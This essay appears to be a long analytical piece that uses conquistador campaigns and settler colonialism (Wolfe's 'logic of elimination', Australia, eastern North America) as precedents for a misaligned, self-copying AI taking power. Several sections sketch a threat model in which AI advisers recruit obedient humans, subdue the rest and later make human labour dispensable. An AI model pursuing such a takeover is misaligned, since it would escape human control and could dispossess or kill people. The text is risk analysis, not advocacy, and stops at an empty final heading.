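# Settler colonialism as a precedent for AI that can copy itself

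## Two kinds of conquest and the question they raise about AI

Between about 1500 and the early twentieth century, Europeans took over the Americas, Australia, most of Africa and large parts of Asia. Some came for what the inhabitants could produce and others for the land, so historians and economists distinguish two kinds of colony. In an extractive colony, a small foreign elite lives off the labour, taxes or trade of a native majority. In a settler colony, the newcomers come to stay, bring or import their own labour, and build a new society on native land.

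*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by the economists Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, uses the Congo under Belgian rule as its leading example of extraction. King Leopold of Belgium favoured compulsory cultivation, with the state buying the crops and reselling them at prices it controlled. By one estimate cited in the paper, taxes on Africans in the Congo took nearly 60 per cent of their income in the 1920s and 1930s. This kind of rule destroyed much of Congolese economic and political life, but it still depended on the Congolese, because the colony had no revenue without people to tax and people to farm.

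Australia is at the other end of the range. Britain shipped convicts there, and most of the early settlers were ex-convicts, who later demanded the jury trials and elected assemblies that Britain had. Acemoglu and colleagues focused on the settlers' dispute with the British government because they wanted to explain why some former colonies are rich today. For Aboriginal Australians, it mattered most that the newcomers wanted the land and had brought their own workforce. Such colonies usually caused displacement, in which a people loses its land and livelihood to newcomers, whether or not its members survive. The historian Patrick Wolfe called the tendency behind this displacement the "logic of elimination".

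Many colonies fell in between. Spanish Mexico was closer to the extractive end, partly because the Spanish Crown limited emigration to keep control of its colonists.

### The conquistador precedent

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the course of AI, looked to Mexico for a precedent for AI takeover. His concern was whether a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject, could take power from humans if it started with almost nothing. He kept meeting people who thought it could not, or could do so only by something close to magic. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes their reasoning that an AI would start in a laboratory with little money and few resources, so it would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

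*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) offered three counterexamples to this from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later his side took the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and had largely finished by 1513.

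Kokotajlo argues that none of these conquerors had an overwhelming technical lead. Their guns were slow to reload, and they fought mostly with swords. Steel armour helped, but many of Cortés's men gave it up for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He guesses that they would have lacked the Europeans' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Europeans had already done this sort of thing in the Canary Islands and along the African coast, while the people they went on to attack had never faced it. An AI with a moderate advantage of the same kind might therefore get further than we would expect from its starting resources.

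Readers objected that Old World diseases contributed heavily to the conquests. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that his lesson held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Afonso's campaign gives some support for withdrawing it, since it involved neither plague nor civil war, but Afonso was seizing ports and never tried to take over whole empires. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* lists disease, an Inca civil war, technology and local alliances as causes of the conquest of Peru. Kokotajlo himself says that smallpox swept through Mexico before the final siege. The caveat therefore seems worth keeping for the two American conquests.

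### Allies to win

Kokotajlo's point about allies matters most for the comparison with settlers. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process, in which a would-be ruler persuades people to obey, beats a rival, gains new allies from the victory and fields them in the next battle. The force can start small because it grows as it wins.

His figures for the last assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs' island capital, in May 1521 give Cortés about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards made up only about half a per cent to a little over one per cent of their own side.

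Historians of the conquest broadly confirm that proportion. Matthew Restall, in the Oxford University Press essay *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), puts the Spanish share of the attackers at less than 1 per cent and counts about a thousand Spaniards at the end of the siege. The Mexican historian Federico Navarrete Linares, in *El tamaño de la guerra de 1521* (2021), also gives a total within Kokotajlo's range. He estimates 100,000 attackers, with another 20,000 to 30,000 porters and helpers.

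Navarrete puts the number of defenders at about 40,000, half of Kokotajlo's lowest figure, but warns that all such numbers are uncertain. If he is right, the siege does not look like a victory against the odds, because the attackers outnumbered the defenders by more than two to one and the defenders were also starving and sick with smallpox. It is still remarkable that so few Spaniards became part of such a large coalition and eventually controlled it.

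It is not even clear that the Spaniards controlled the coalition. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, the central Mexican people that included the Aztecs, and many had been subjects of the empire. They came and went as they judged best. In late June 1521 the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 more, whom they executed on top of the main temple. Restall relates that tens of thousands of the native besiegers then went home to their families and fields, and came back in July, once the defence was failing. Cortés reported that the natives had acted under his orders throughout, a story Navarrete (2021) calls almost fictitious. Navarrete notes that in October 1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of their capital, the city-state of Tlaxcala demanded more from him in return for renewing its support. His acceptance of those terms suggests that he could not do without his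 allies.

Restall also disputes the speed of the conquest. Kokotajlo writes of Cortés that "Two years later, he ruled the place." In Restall's account, the thousand Spaniards of August 1521 were very far from controlling Mexico, and two native city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were better placed to dominate the region. Campaigns in and around the old empire went on for another 26 years, and native fighters still outnumbered the Spaniards in them. Restall traces the idea of an astonishing feat by a handful of men to the conquistadors, who wrote to promote their own services. His account weakens Kokotajlo's case that a small force can take an empire quickly, but supports a stronger version of Kokotajlo's claim about allies.

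The Spaniards still needed allies after their first victory. The rulers of Huejotzingo, another Nahua city, told the Spanish king in 1560 that their people had fought in campaigns from Michoacan to Guatemala. Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012), an extract from Restall's book on the myths of the conquest, includes that letter and a Maya record of 1541. When the Spaniards came to the Maya town of Calkini to accept its submission, Nahua auxiliaries arrived ahead of them and collected the tribute. As late as the 1690s, Maya companies under their own officers, some carrying muskets, were fighting other Maya on Spain's behalf.

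Peru followed the same pattern with smaller numbers. When the Inca ruler Manco besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536, the garrison had 196 Spaniards, some 500 Chachapoya and Cañari allies by HistoryNet's count, and a few African and Morisco slaves. The number of native supporters grew to more than 4,000 during the siege as two of Manco's brothers changed sides.

### Native labour to profit

The conquerors needed other people to profit from the conquest as well as to win it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the main aim of Spanish and Portuguese colonization as gold and other valuables, and the few thousand Spaniards relied on others to mine the gold and grow the food. Soon after the conquest, the Crown granted rights to native labour along with land, under a system called the *encomienda*. A commenter in the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the conquistadors at first left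 native power structures mostly in place. They did not speak the languages, so they worked through local elites and took over the existing tribute and labour duties. This is co-option, meaning rule that keeps native people where they are and uses their work, their leaders or their soldiers.

Being needed gave native people some leverage. Tlaxcala could demand better terms, and it kept a favoured status under Spanish rule. But the Spaniards later broke the treaties they had signed with their allies, and Navarrete estimates that war and epidemics between 1519 and 1521 killed half or more of the population of the Aztec capital and its twin city, Tlatelolco. Conquerors can do appalling harm to a population they need, particularly if they need only part of it, or if disease kills people they would have preferred to put to work.

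In Kokotajlo's picture of an AI takeover, the AI needs local allies, as Cortés did. He suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, rather than between humans and robots. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down the humans who don't. The obedient humans have the same role as the Tlaxcalans, and the AI has to recruit them, reward them and keep enough of them loyal, at least for a while.

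### A conqueror that can copy itself

Unlike Cortés, an AI can be copied, which bears on both needs. A trained AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who holds the file can duplicate it in the time it takes to move the data, and can run it on as many suitable computers as they can get. All the running copies begin with the same skills, and if training has left the model with goals that its makers would reject, they begin with those too. They may behave differently later, since each gets its own instructions and work. A human commander who wants one more loyal soldier has to persuade or pay a stranger, bring someone from home, or wait for a child to grow up.

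Suppose Cortés had been able to copy his men. Between six and eight doublings of his 1,000 Spaniards would have matched his native allies in number. He would not have had to offer Tlaxcala anything for its help, or fear that most of his army would go home after a setback. After taking Tenochtitlan, he could have copied miners, farmers and tax clerks too. Mexico's land and silver would have been just as valuable to him, but its people could have offered him nothing that his copies could not provide. He would then have resembled the settlers in Australia much more than the historical Cortés, except that his numbers would have grown far faster.

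Copying an AI's file does not copy the computer it runs on. Chips need factories and a power supply, and people still do much of the work of building and maintaining both. An AI with a million copies but no robots could do a great deal of planning and programming, but it would still need people to repair electrical transformers. It would stop depending on human labour only once it had a self-sufficient AI economy, meaning machines that could power, repair, build and defend themselves without human work. Until then it would have some of Cortés's reasons for keeping people on its side. The strength of those reasons would depend on how many copies the available hardware could run and what those copies could do.

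This raises two questions. The first is whether a misaligned, self-copying AI would resemble the small band that lives by alliances or the settlers who bring their own workforce. It could also start out like the small band and later become like the settlers. The second question is what happened historically to people whose labour the newcomers did not need.

### What an analogy can prove

Kokotajlo used his cases of conquest to refute the claim that no force can take over a region without first outmatching everyone in it. One counterexample is enough for that. He added that the cases do not prove anything about AI, even if they are suggestive.

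We cannot estimate a probability from these cases. Kokotajlo began with two famous successes, predicted that there would be others like them, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. He has a fair reply to the charge of cherry-picking, which is that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell, so there was no long list of comparable empires that had held out. But when a listener asked about failed conquistadors, he could only guess that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered about and starved, and he did not know how often such attempts had failed in the rest of the world.

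The harder problem for the settler comparison is that historians disagree about why settlers displaced native peoples. If they did it because they had no use for native labour, the lesson may extend to an AI that has no use for human labour. If they did it because farming families needed the same fields, because they despised the people they found there, or because epidemics had already emptied much of the land, the lesson extends only to an AI whose situation contains something similar.

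## The logic of elimination and its critics

Patrick Wolfe, a British-born historian who worked in Australia, gave the best-known explanation of why settlers displaced native peoples. He argued that settlers came for the land and could get other people to work it, so they treated its inhabitants as an obstacle. He was publishing versions of this idea by 1994 and kept refining it until his death in 2016. Other writers usually start from his *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006).

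### From land to elimination

A mine owner in an extractive colony relies on native workers to dig the ore, and loses money if they leave or die. But farmers who mean to stay and pass the land on to their children want the land itself, which the people already living there need for food. Wolfe therefore thought that access to territory was the main motive for elimination, and that race and religion were secondary.

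Land is worth little unless someone works it, but Wolfe (2013) argues in *The Settler Complex* that settlers mostly found workers other than native people, which limited any bargaining power native people might have had. He accepts that colonists usually began by trying to get the natives to work for them, but says that outside a few industries they soon gave up. According to Wolfe, native workers could escape easily because their own people were all around them. They also died in large numbers from diseases that Africans, who lived closer to Europe, had shared with Europeans for centuries. Wolfe adds that it was bad policy to rely on people one was trying to get rid of. That last reason assumes part of what he is trying to explain, since it applies only to settlers who already wanted the natives gone. The other two reasons don't, and historians can check both against the records of particular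 colonies.

Native people were dispensable because settlers could get other workers who were easier to control, not because natives were unable to work. Colonists in Fiji dismissed the Fijians as labourers and brought in South Asians indentured for a term of years. Yet the sugar planters of Queensland, in Australia, shipped in Fijians and found them well suited to the work, so the planters did not have to rely on local Aboriginal people. Jean-Baptiste Le Moyne de Bienville, the founder of New Orleans, advised the French crown to exchange local Indians for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean. He reasoned that the Indians could hardly run away from an island, and that the Africans in Louisiana would be too afraid of the surrounding Indians to run. In both cases the colonists preferred workers who were a long way from home.

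Wolfe (2016) argues in *Traces of History* that the settlers' advantage was quantitative and had nothing to do with cultural aptitude. Settlers could draw on the rest of the world for more settlers, capital and unfree workers. Native societies had to support themselves from what remained of their own territory, which kept shrinking as settlers and their livestock moved in. Settlers could therefore replace their losses after a defeat, while native people often could not. An AI that can copy itself could replace lost copies in the same way, as long as it had the hardware.

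The last step explains why the pressure continues after the fighting stops. Wolfe's most quoted phrase is that invasion "is a structure not an event". Once surrounded by settlers, the surviving natives can no longer block the farms, but they still have a claim to the country that predates the settlers' own. In Wolfe's view, shutting them out of settler society preserves a separate native sovereignty alongside the settlers' state, so governments turn to absorbing them instead. Imported groups posed no such difficulty, because settlers held that these groups had given up their sovereignty before arriving.

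Wolfe developed this part of the theory in response to events in Australia in the early 1990s. In 1992 the High Court accepted that Aboriginal people could still hold title to their land, provided they could prove a continuous presence on it. Unlike most commentators, Wolfe saw the ruling as a continuation of the past rather than a break with it, because the people whom settlers had driven off most thoroughly would have the hardest time proving that they had stayed.

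### What counts as elimination

Wolfe called settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". He used "elimination" to mean the end of native peoples as peoples, which settlers could bring about by killing, expelling, confining or assimilating them. Governments assimilated native people by dividing communal land into individual plots, taking children from their families to raise them as white, and no longer counting people of mixed descent as native. In an interview for The Pinky Show's *what is settler colonialism*, Wolfe described assimilation as a way of getting rid of natives by converting them into settlers. Lorenzo Veracini, the other leading theorist of settler colonialism, calls all these methods "transfer" and distinguishes 26 kinds.

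The 1948 United Nations convention defines genocide by an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. A government can end a people's hold on its land without that intent, for example by moving the whole people elsewhere or making its members citizens one by one. Wolfe also wanted a term that covered what settlers built as well as what they destroyed, because they dissolved native societies to put a new one on the same land. He still thought that some of Australia's assimilation policies, though they looked gentler, fell squarely within the convention, which counts the forcible transfer of children as genocide when it is done with intent to destroy the group.

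The breadth of the term is a problem, though. *Settler colonial studies* (Schayegh 2024), a historian's review of the field, quotes the Australian historian Tim Rowse, who points out that "eliminate" and "destroy" do not necessarily mean physical extermination in Wolfe's writing. If a massacre, a mission school, a grant of citizenship and a court ruling in favour of native title can all be elimination, it is hard to say what a settler government could do that would count against the theory. The distinction between these forms also matters when settler colonialism is used as a precedent for AI, because a future in which humans lose their land and political power would be very bad, but different from one in which they die.

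### Land from one people, labour from another

Wolfe's best evidence comes from *Land, Labor, and Difference* (2001), which compared the histories of African Americans, Native Americans, Afro-Brazilians and Aboriginal Australians. He argued that Europeans had treated these groups differently because they wanted land from some and labour from others.

In the American South, settlers wanted both land and labour. Wolfe quotes the historian Ronald Takaki, who wrote that the United States uprooted some 70,000 people from five Indian nations and moved hundreds of thousands of Black people into the Southwest to work the soil as slaves. American universities usually treat these as separate subjects, but Wolfe sees them as parts of the same expansion. He connects them to the philosopher John Locke, who held that people acquire private property by mixing their labour with land. In the South, Wolfe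 says, Black people supplied the labour and Indians the land, and the property belonged to white people.

American rules treated mixed ancestry in opposite ways for Black people and Indians. No amount of white ancestry released a person from slavery, so slaveholders gained slaves from children of mixed descent. The enslaved population kept growing after the United States stopped importing slaves in 1808. After slavery ended, the "one-drop rule" classified anyone with a known African ancestor as Black. For Indians, officials treated white ancestry as diluting and eventually erasing native identity. Under "blood quantum" rules, which measure descent in fractions, people with too much non-Indian ancestry were no longer counted as members of the tribe. Intermarriage therefore tended to increase the number of people counted as Black and reduce the number counted as Indian.

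Australian settlers called Aboriginal people black but treated their ancestry much as Americans treated Indian ancestry. Officials took light-skinned Aboriginal children to raise them in white society. Wolfe remarks that if Australia had applied the one-drop rule instead, its Aboriginal population would have risen sharply overnight.

White Americans despised both Black and Indigenous people, yet they wanted more of the first and fewer of the second, which is good evidence that contempt alone does not explain displacement. But racial rules match economic interest only loosely. Brazil also enslaved Africans for their labour, and it ended up with a continuum of colour categories and an official policy of whitening the population through immigration and intermarriage. Wolfe attributes much of the difference to Portugal, which already had a distinct kind of maritime empire when it began shipping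 slaves across the Atlantic. The timing in the United States does not fit well either, because the rule that classified anyone with Black ancestry as Black hardened after emancipation, when nobody could profit any longer by owning the children it covered. Wolfe argues that slavery had kept the races apart by law, and that white people turned to racial rules when that barrier fell.

Wolfe himself warned against explaining everything by interests. He thought competition for jobs might explain much ruthless treatment of Black Americans, but not the public torture at lynchings in the South, which grew far more extreme from around 1890. He also observed that abolition had removed one restraint on killing Black people, which was their value as somebody's property. Southern landowners still needed Black workers, but they no longer had a financial stake in keeping any particular worker alive, and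 this made Black people's lives less secure. An economy can therefore depend on a group's labour while giving its members very little protection.

### Whose labour the settlers brought

Wolfe was struck by how much settlers talked about their own hard work and how heavily they relied on other people's. The workers they brought with them had usually been coerced before they reached the colony, as slaves, convicts or indentured labourers. According to Schayegh, millions of indentured workers, especially from India and China, went to European colonies and white settler colonies. In Australia, most of the convicts and bound workers were white, apart from the Pacific islanders on Queensland's sugar plantations.

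So the settlers still depended on other people's work, and used one subordinate population to make another dispensable. Wolfe nevertheless divided natives strictly from settlers. He put even enslaved Africans on the settler side because their presence, chosen or not, helped to dispossess the natives. Veracini instead distinguished three groups, the settlers, the natives and the "exogenous others" whom settlers brought from elsewhere.

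Veracini's version seems more useful here, because whether the settlers need the natives depends on the third party. An AI that filled the third party's role with copies sharing its goals would not face the escapes and revolts that slave owners feared.

Settlers also relied on natives by taking over land that native people had already improved. Aboriginal Australians had used fire for millennia to keep country open and to contain larger blazes. The first British settlers admired the park-like landscape as a gift of nature and moved in their sheep and cattle. Wolfe says they then stopped the burning, which within a few years set off the cycle of massive bushfires that Australia still has. They had judged the natives dispensable without finding out what the natives did. An AI that took over cities, mines and power grids from humans would also depend on earlier human work, and could make a similar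 mistake about what kept them running.

### Two demands

Veracini separated colonialism from settler colonialism more sharply than Wolfe did. He reduces the difference to two demands that newcomers can make of the people already there: "work for me" and "go away". The first requires a lasting relationship, because a ruling elite that lives off native labour has to keep the natives in place generation after generation. Settlers who make the second demand want to reproduce themselves, with their families, farms and parliaments, and they would succeed most fully if there were no natives left to rule.

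His second difference is that extractive rule keeps the colony clearly separate from the state that owns it, whereas settlers want a country of their own and often end up rejecting the government that sent them.

Veracini grants that the two forms are mixed in any actual colony, and that a wish to exploit native people always goes along with some wish to displace them. His distinction is best read as one between ways of dominating people, and the same conqueror can use several of them. In Wolfe's account, colonists demand native people's labor when they arrive, then switch to demanding that they leave when other workers are found. An AI that began by exploiting people, as Cortés did, could also switch to displacing them.

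### Native workers and missing colonies

Plenty of native people did work for settlers. Wolfe lists Andean mining, the Australian cattle industry and sexual servitude as exceptions in a single bracket, but these are large exceptions. In 1966, Aboriginal stockmen were still important enough to northern Australia's cattle stations that the Gurindji people could strike over equal pay, and with help from trade unions they succeeded. The historian Andrés Reséndez estimates in *The Other Slavery* (2016) that colonizers and their successors enslaved 2.5 to 5 million native people across the Americas between Columbus's arrival and 1900.

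Wolfe can reply that many of these people worked in mines, in households or on cattle stations in country too dry for dense settlement, where the newcomers either were not farmers or had few other workers to choose from. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the theory, because native labour is then dispensable only in some places and industries, and which ones is an empirical question.

Southern Africa is a harder case, because white settlers there came to stay and took most of the best land, but had Africans work it. The American historian Robin Kelley argued in 2017 that the settlers wanted the land and the labour but not the people. They broke up African communities while keeping African workers, so they combined elimination with the exploitation of labour, which Wolfe had assigned to different kinds of colony.

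Wolfe answered that South Africa was a colony with settlers but not a settler colony, a classification that specialists dispute. If every colony where natives do most of the work is excluded, it becomes true by definition that settler colonies don't depend on native labour, and the idea can no longer be tested against history. A better answer would have been that South Africa supports his premise, since the settlers there needed African workers and Africans remained the great majority of the population.

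Schayegh finds the same difficulty across the field. Its scholars have in principle counted only places where settlers became the majority and won independence. This leaves out French Algeria and Portuguese Angola, where large settler populations lived and worked in much the same way until colonial rule ended. Of the 243 articles he counted from the first eleven years of the journal *Settler Colonial Studies*, 84 per cent covered just five countries: Israel/Palestine, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Theorists who define settler colonies by their success cannot learn from them how often settlers succeed, and Kokotajlo's use of famous conquistadors has the same problem.

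Colonial rulers who needed native labour also killed on an enormous scale. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold owned personally from 1885 to 1908, company managers forced people to work with such violence that several hundred thousand or even millions died. Schayegh concludes that exploitation and elimination are overlapping variants of one approach, since a ruler who works people to death regards them as expendable. He adds that the native peoples of some extractive colonies suffered far more killing than those of some settler colonies, such as Canada.

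The two categories still seem worth keeping apart, because a settler who wanted only the land had no interest in keeping native people alive. Schayegh also notes that colonial governments did have such an interest, and fought sleeping sickness partly to preserve native labour. The need for workers gives a ruler some reason to stop killing, but that reason is weak when the managers giving the orders can replace the dead and do not bear the loss themselves.

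### Native power and survival

Many scholars, including many Indigenous scholars, object that Wolfe made the outcome look inevitable. Some of this criticism dates from his first publications. In 1995 Donald Denoon, who had written a comparative history of settler societies, admitted that the book had underplayed what native people did, and called the struggle "unequal but not one-sided". The historian Jean O'Brien observes that Wolfe accepted in principle that native people shaped events but rarely examined how they did so in particular cases. Shino Konishi, an Aboriginal historian, has argued for histories in which Aboriginal lives are more than a response to colonization.

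Kauanui's *A Structure, Not an Event* (2016) keeps Wolfe's framework and adds the idea of "enduring indigeneity", which has two senses. Native peoples endure despite the effort to eliminate them, and settler states have to endure native peoples, whose presence they have never overcome. Pekka Hämäläinen's *The Comanche Empire* (2008) departs further from Wolfe by portraying a native power that dominated the southern plains of North America for about a century and took captives, horses and tribute from its colonial neighbours.

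Wolfe partly answered this. He described racial rule as a project that colonizers never finish and have to keep up because native people keep resisting. A government that had eliminated a people would not need policies to absorb them. He mentioned that Plains Indians used horses, which the Spanish had brought, to hold off American domination until the second half of the nineteenth century, and that the Māori turned the imported potato to their advantage. He therefore recognized resistance, but these examples don't explain why it sometimes worked, or when the pressure on native peoples might ease. Two historians of early America, Jeffrey Ostler and Nancy Shoemaker, prefer to call settler colonialism "a process, not a structure or an event", which leaves room for it to change direction.

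Settler colonialism changed direction somewhat in the twentieth century. Native death rates in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell from the 1930s and 1940s, and birth rates rose. Native movements later won land agreements and more self-government. Schayegh credits their organizing, along with the relatively open politics of these countries and their governments' wish to look respectable during the Cold War. The Gurindji strikers used their labour as leverage, but much of the pressure on governments came through courts, public opinion and the United Nations. Settlers' need for native labour was therefore only one restraint on them. The others depended on institutions that settlers had built for themselves and on outsiders whose opinion they cared about, and an AI that had defeated all human opposition might have neither.

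### Intentions and results

Wolfe's critics make two complaints about intention that are easily confused. One is that he mistook settlers' fantasies of a country without natives for a description of what happened, and so overlooked Indigenous survival. The other is that he saw a long run of bad results and inferred an intention behind them.

He took up the second complaint in *Against the Intentional Fallacy* (2012), which deals with law and policy in the United States. He argued that the results for Indians were consistently bad, although judges and officials often spoke as if they intended something better. He blamed historians and legal scholars who concentrate on individual intentions for supporting that rhetoric. On his view, nobody has to plan an elimination. If thousands of families each want a farm and a land office registers their titles, together they will dispossess a people many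 of them have never met.

This makes Wolfe's argument more relevant to AI, since a misaligned AI could displace humans to use their land and energy without hating them. But the outcomes alone don't establish their cause. Epidemics, rapid settler population growth, a land boom and racial hatred could each have produced much of the same record, and in most settler colonies they all occurred together. To find out how much the demand for labour mattered, historians need to compare places that were alike in these other ways, or follow one place as its demand for native labour rose or fell.

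Wolfe mentions an example of the second kind. Around the Great Lakes of North America, European fur traders relied on native hunters and middlemen, and the two sides intermarried and shared the region for generations. The trade made native people dependent on European goods, but Wolfe thought it intruded on their lives far less than the industrial economy that followed, in which settlers had no use for native middlemen and wanted the land for themselves.

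That supports a more modest claim than Wolfe's. Newcomers who want a people's land tend to displace them, and the tendency is stronger the less they need that people's work. That need depends on what the alternatives cost, including the cost of controlling the workers, and can change within a lifetime.

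## Two case histories: Australia and eastern North America

In eastern North America and Australia, British colonists and their descendants took nearly all the land, and the native population fell by well over half. If the colonists could do this because they no longer needed native people, then native people should have kept most of their land while the colonists still needed them, and lost it soon afterwards. The record in eastern North America fits that order fairly well. Australia is a harder test, because the colonists there needed less from Aboriginal people to begin with.

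### New England and Virginia while the colonists were few

The *Mayflower* brought 102 passengers to Plymouth, in what is now Massachusetts, late in 1620, and about half of them were dead by spring. The survivors planted corn in fields that the people of Patuxet, a Wampanoag village, had cleared before an epidemic killed nearly all of them between 1616 and 1619. Tisquantum, a Patuxet man who had missed the epidemic because an English captain had kidnapped him, taught the colonists to grow the corn. In March 1621 they and the Wampanoag leader Ousamequin, whom they called Massasoit, agreed to help each other in war. Ousamequin wanted support against the Narragansett, a neighbouring people whom the epidemic had largely spared.

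The English in Virginia depended even more on their neighbours. They founded Jamestown in 1607 and lived partly on corn they bought or seized from the peoples under the paramount chief Powhatan. When Powhatan cut them off in the winter of 1609–10, only about 60 of several hundred colonists survived.

The New Englanders also needed native allies to win their first large war. In 1637 fewer than a hundred English soldiers and several hundred Mohegan and Narragansett warriors attacked a fortified Pequot village on the Mystic River in Connecticut. The English set fire to the village and killed at least 400 people, many of them women and children. Uncas, the Mohegan leader and a rival of the Pequot leadership, used the newcomers for his own purposes, as the Tlaxcalans had in Mexico. After the war he absorbed many of the surviving Pequots and became one of the most powerful native leaders in the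 region.

But the English, unlike Cortés, were bringing over their own population. Around 20,000 colonists reached New England by the early 1640s, mostly in families, and their numbers kept growing after immigration had almost stopped, reaching some 60,000 by 1675. By then the native population of southern New England had fallen from at least 70,000 before the epidemics to perhaps 20,000. Native people also had less to sell. Hunters had killed most of the beaver near the coast, and in 1661 Massachusetts ended the legal-tender status of wampum, the native-made shell beads that colonists had used as money.

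Ousamequin's peace lasted 54 years. His son Metacom went to war in 1675, after years of disputes over land and over English courts that claimed authority over his people. His side destroyed about a dozen English towns but lost the war. The colonists sold hundreds of captives into slavery overseas.

Mohegan and Pequot fighters helped the colonists win, and a native man serving in a colonial company shot Metacom. So the colonists were still using native auxiliaries after they had come to outnumber native people by about three to one. But they could now survive without native goodwill, so they could offer their allies less in return for it. The Mohegans stayed loyal throughout, then spent much of the following century suing Connecticut to recover land. They lost the case in 1773.

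### Native power between rival empires

Farther inland, native peoples could choose between two empires. *The Middle Ground* (1991), Richard White's history of the Great Lakes region from 1650 to 1815, describes how French officials and Algonquian-speaking villagers worked out shared customs for trade, marriage and settling murders. Neither side could command the other. A French governor who wanted warriors to fight Britain had to give presents and mediate his allies' quarrels. When an ally killed a Frenchman, the governor often had to accept goods or captives in compensation rather than hang the killer.

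France had a good reason to put up with this. By 1760 New France had fewer than 70,000 colonists, while Britain's mainland colonies had about 1.6 million, so the French could hold the interior only with native help. Native people supplied furs and soldiers, which gave them a strong bargaining position even though few worked for the French as labourers.

Britain conquered New France in 1760, and the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the presents to native peoples because he saw no reason to buy good behaviour. In 1763 a native coalition associated with the Odawa leader Pontiac captured eight British forts. Britain resumed the presents, and the same year it prohibited colonists from settling west of the Appalachians. Native peoples had lost France as an alternative ally, but they could still make a war expensive for Britain.

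Meanwhile, the colonies' population, including enslaved Africans, grew from about 250,000 in 1700 to 1.2 million in 1750 and 3.9 million in 1790. The historian Peter Wood estimates that native people made up about four-fifths of the population between Virginia and eastern Texas in 1685, but only about 3 per cent, or some 56,000 people, by 1790. Their numbers fell by more than two-thirds over that century, but their share fell mostly because the white and Black populations grew.

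The new United States at first sought native allies. It signed its first treaty with a native nation, the Delawares, in 1778, when it wanted to march through their country to attack the British at Detroit. The treaty raised the possibility of a native state, headed by the Delawares, with representation in Congress. That state was never created, and in 1782 Pennsylvania militiamen murdered 96 unarmed Christian Delawares at the mission village of Gnadenhutten.

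In 1791 a native coalition in Ohio destroyed an American army, killing more than 600 soldiers, but the United States was able to raise another army, which won in 1794. The coalition's nations gave up most of Ohio the next year. Ohio's settler population grew from 45,000 in 1800 to more than 580,000 in 1820. Trade also became a way of getting land. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson privately advised William Henry Harrison, governor of Indiana Territory, to let influential Indians run into debt at government trading posts so that they would sell land to pay it off.

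The last chance to play one power against another came in the War of 1812, when the Shawnee leader Tecumseh and his coalition fought beside Britain. Tecumseh died in battle in 1813. At the peace talks, Britain dropped its demand for a native buffer state and settled for an American promise to give native peoples back what they had held in 1811. The United States did not keep that promise. White ends his book there because the Americans no longer needed native people as allies or feared that they would ally with another power.

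In the South, Andrew Jackson beat one faction of the Creek nation in 1814 with hundreds of Cherokees and other Creeks fighting on his side. He then made the Creeks sign away more than 20 million acres, much of which belonged to the Creeks who had helped him.

### Removal, reservations and treaties

A War Department report of 1825 counted about 129,000 native people inside the states and organized territories, with claims to some 77 million acres. The United States had about 12.9 million people by 1830, so native people were roughly 1 per cent of the population, but they still held a great deal of good cotton land. That year Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which authorized the president to exchange land in the east for land beyond the Mississippi. The government expelled about 80,000 people over the following decade.

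The Cherokees had done most of what American officials said native people should do. They farmed, ran a newspaper, adopted a written constitution in 1827, and in some cases owned slaves. In a 1791 treaty, the United States had "solemnly" guaranteed them all the land they had not ceded. Georgia extended its laws over their territory anyway. The Cherokees went to the Supreme Court and won in 1832, but Jackson, by then president, did nothing to make Georgia obey. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees without authority from their government signed a treaty giving up all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi. The Cherokee government protested with a petition of about 15,000 names, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. Soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokees in 1838, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 died in the camps or on the way west.

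Disease explains removal less than it explains any other part of the American story. Counts of the eastern Cherokees rose from about 12,400 in 1809 to 16,500 in 1835, so the government was expelling a growing population. White neighbours wanted the Cherokees' land and held enslaved people who could work it.

The Senate ratified about 370 treaties with native nations before Congress stopped making them in 1871. The later treaties seldom lasted longer than the earlier ones. In 1868 the United States set aside the western half of present-day South Dakota for the Sioux, but Congress took the Black Hills from them in 1877, after miners found gold there. After 1887 the government divided many reservations into family plots and sold what it called the surplus to settlers. Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

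The 1900 census counted about 237,000 American Indians, close to the lowest number on record. Scholars disagree widely about how far the population had fallen by then. Estimates of the population before Europeans arrived in what is now the contiguous United States range from under 1 million to more than 5 million. In the 2020 census, 9.7 million people identified as wholly or partly American Indian or Alaska Native. Births account for only part of the recovery, because people have also become more likely to report that ancestry over the past few decades.

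Removal was also never complete, even in the east. Some Cherokees stayed in the mountains of North Carolina, and several Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) nations kept reservations in New York. In Florida the Seminoles fought from the swamps for seven years. About 1,500 American soldiers died before the government gave up, with a few hundred Seminoles still there.

### Convicts and sheep

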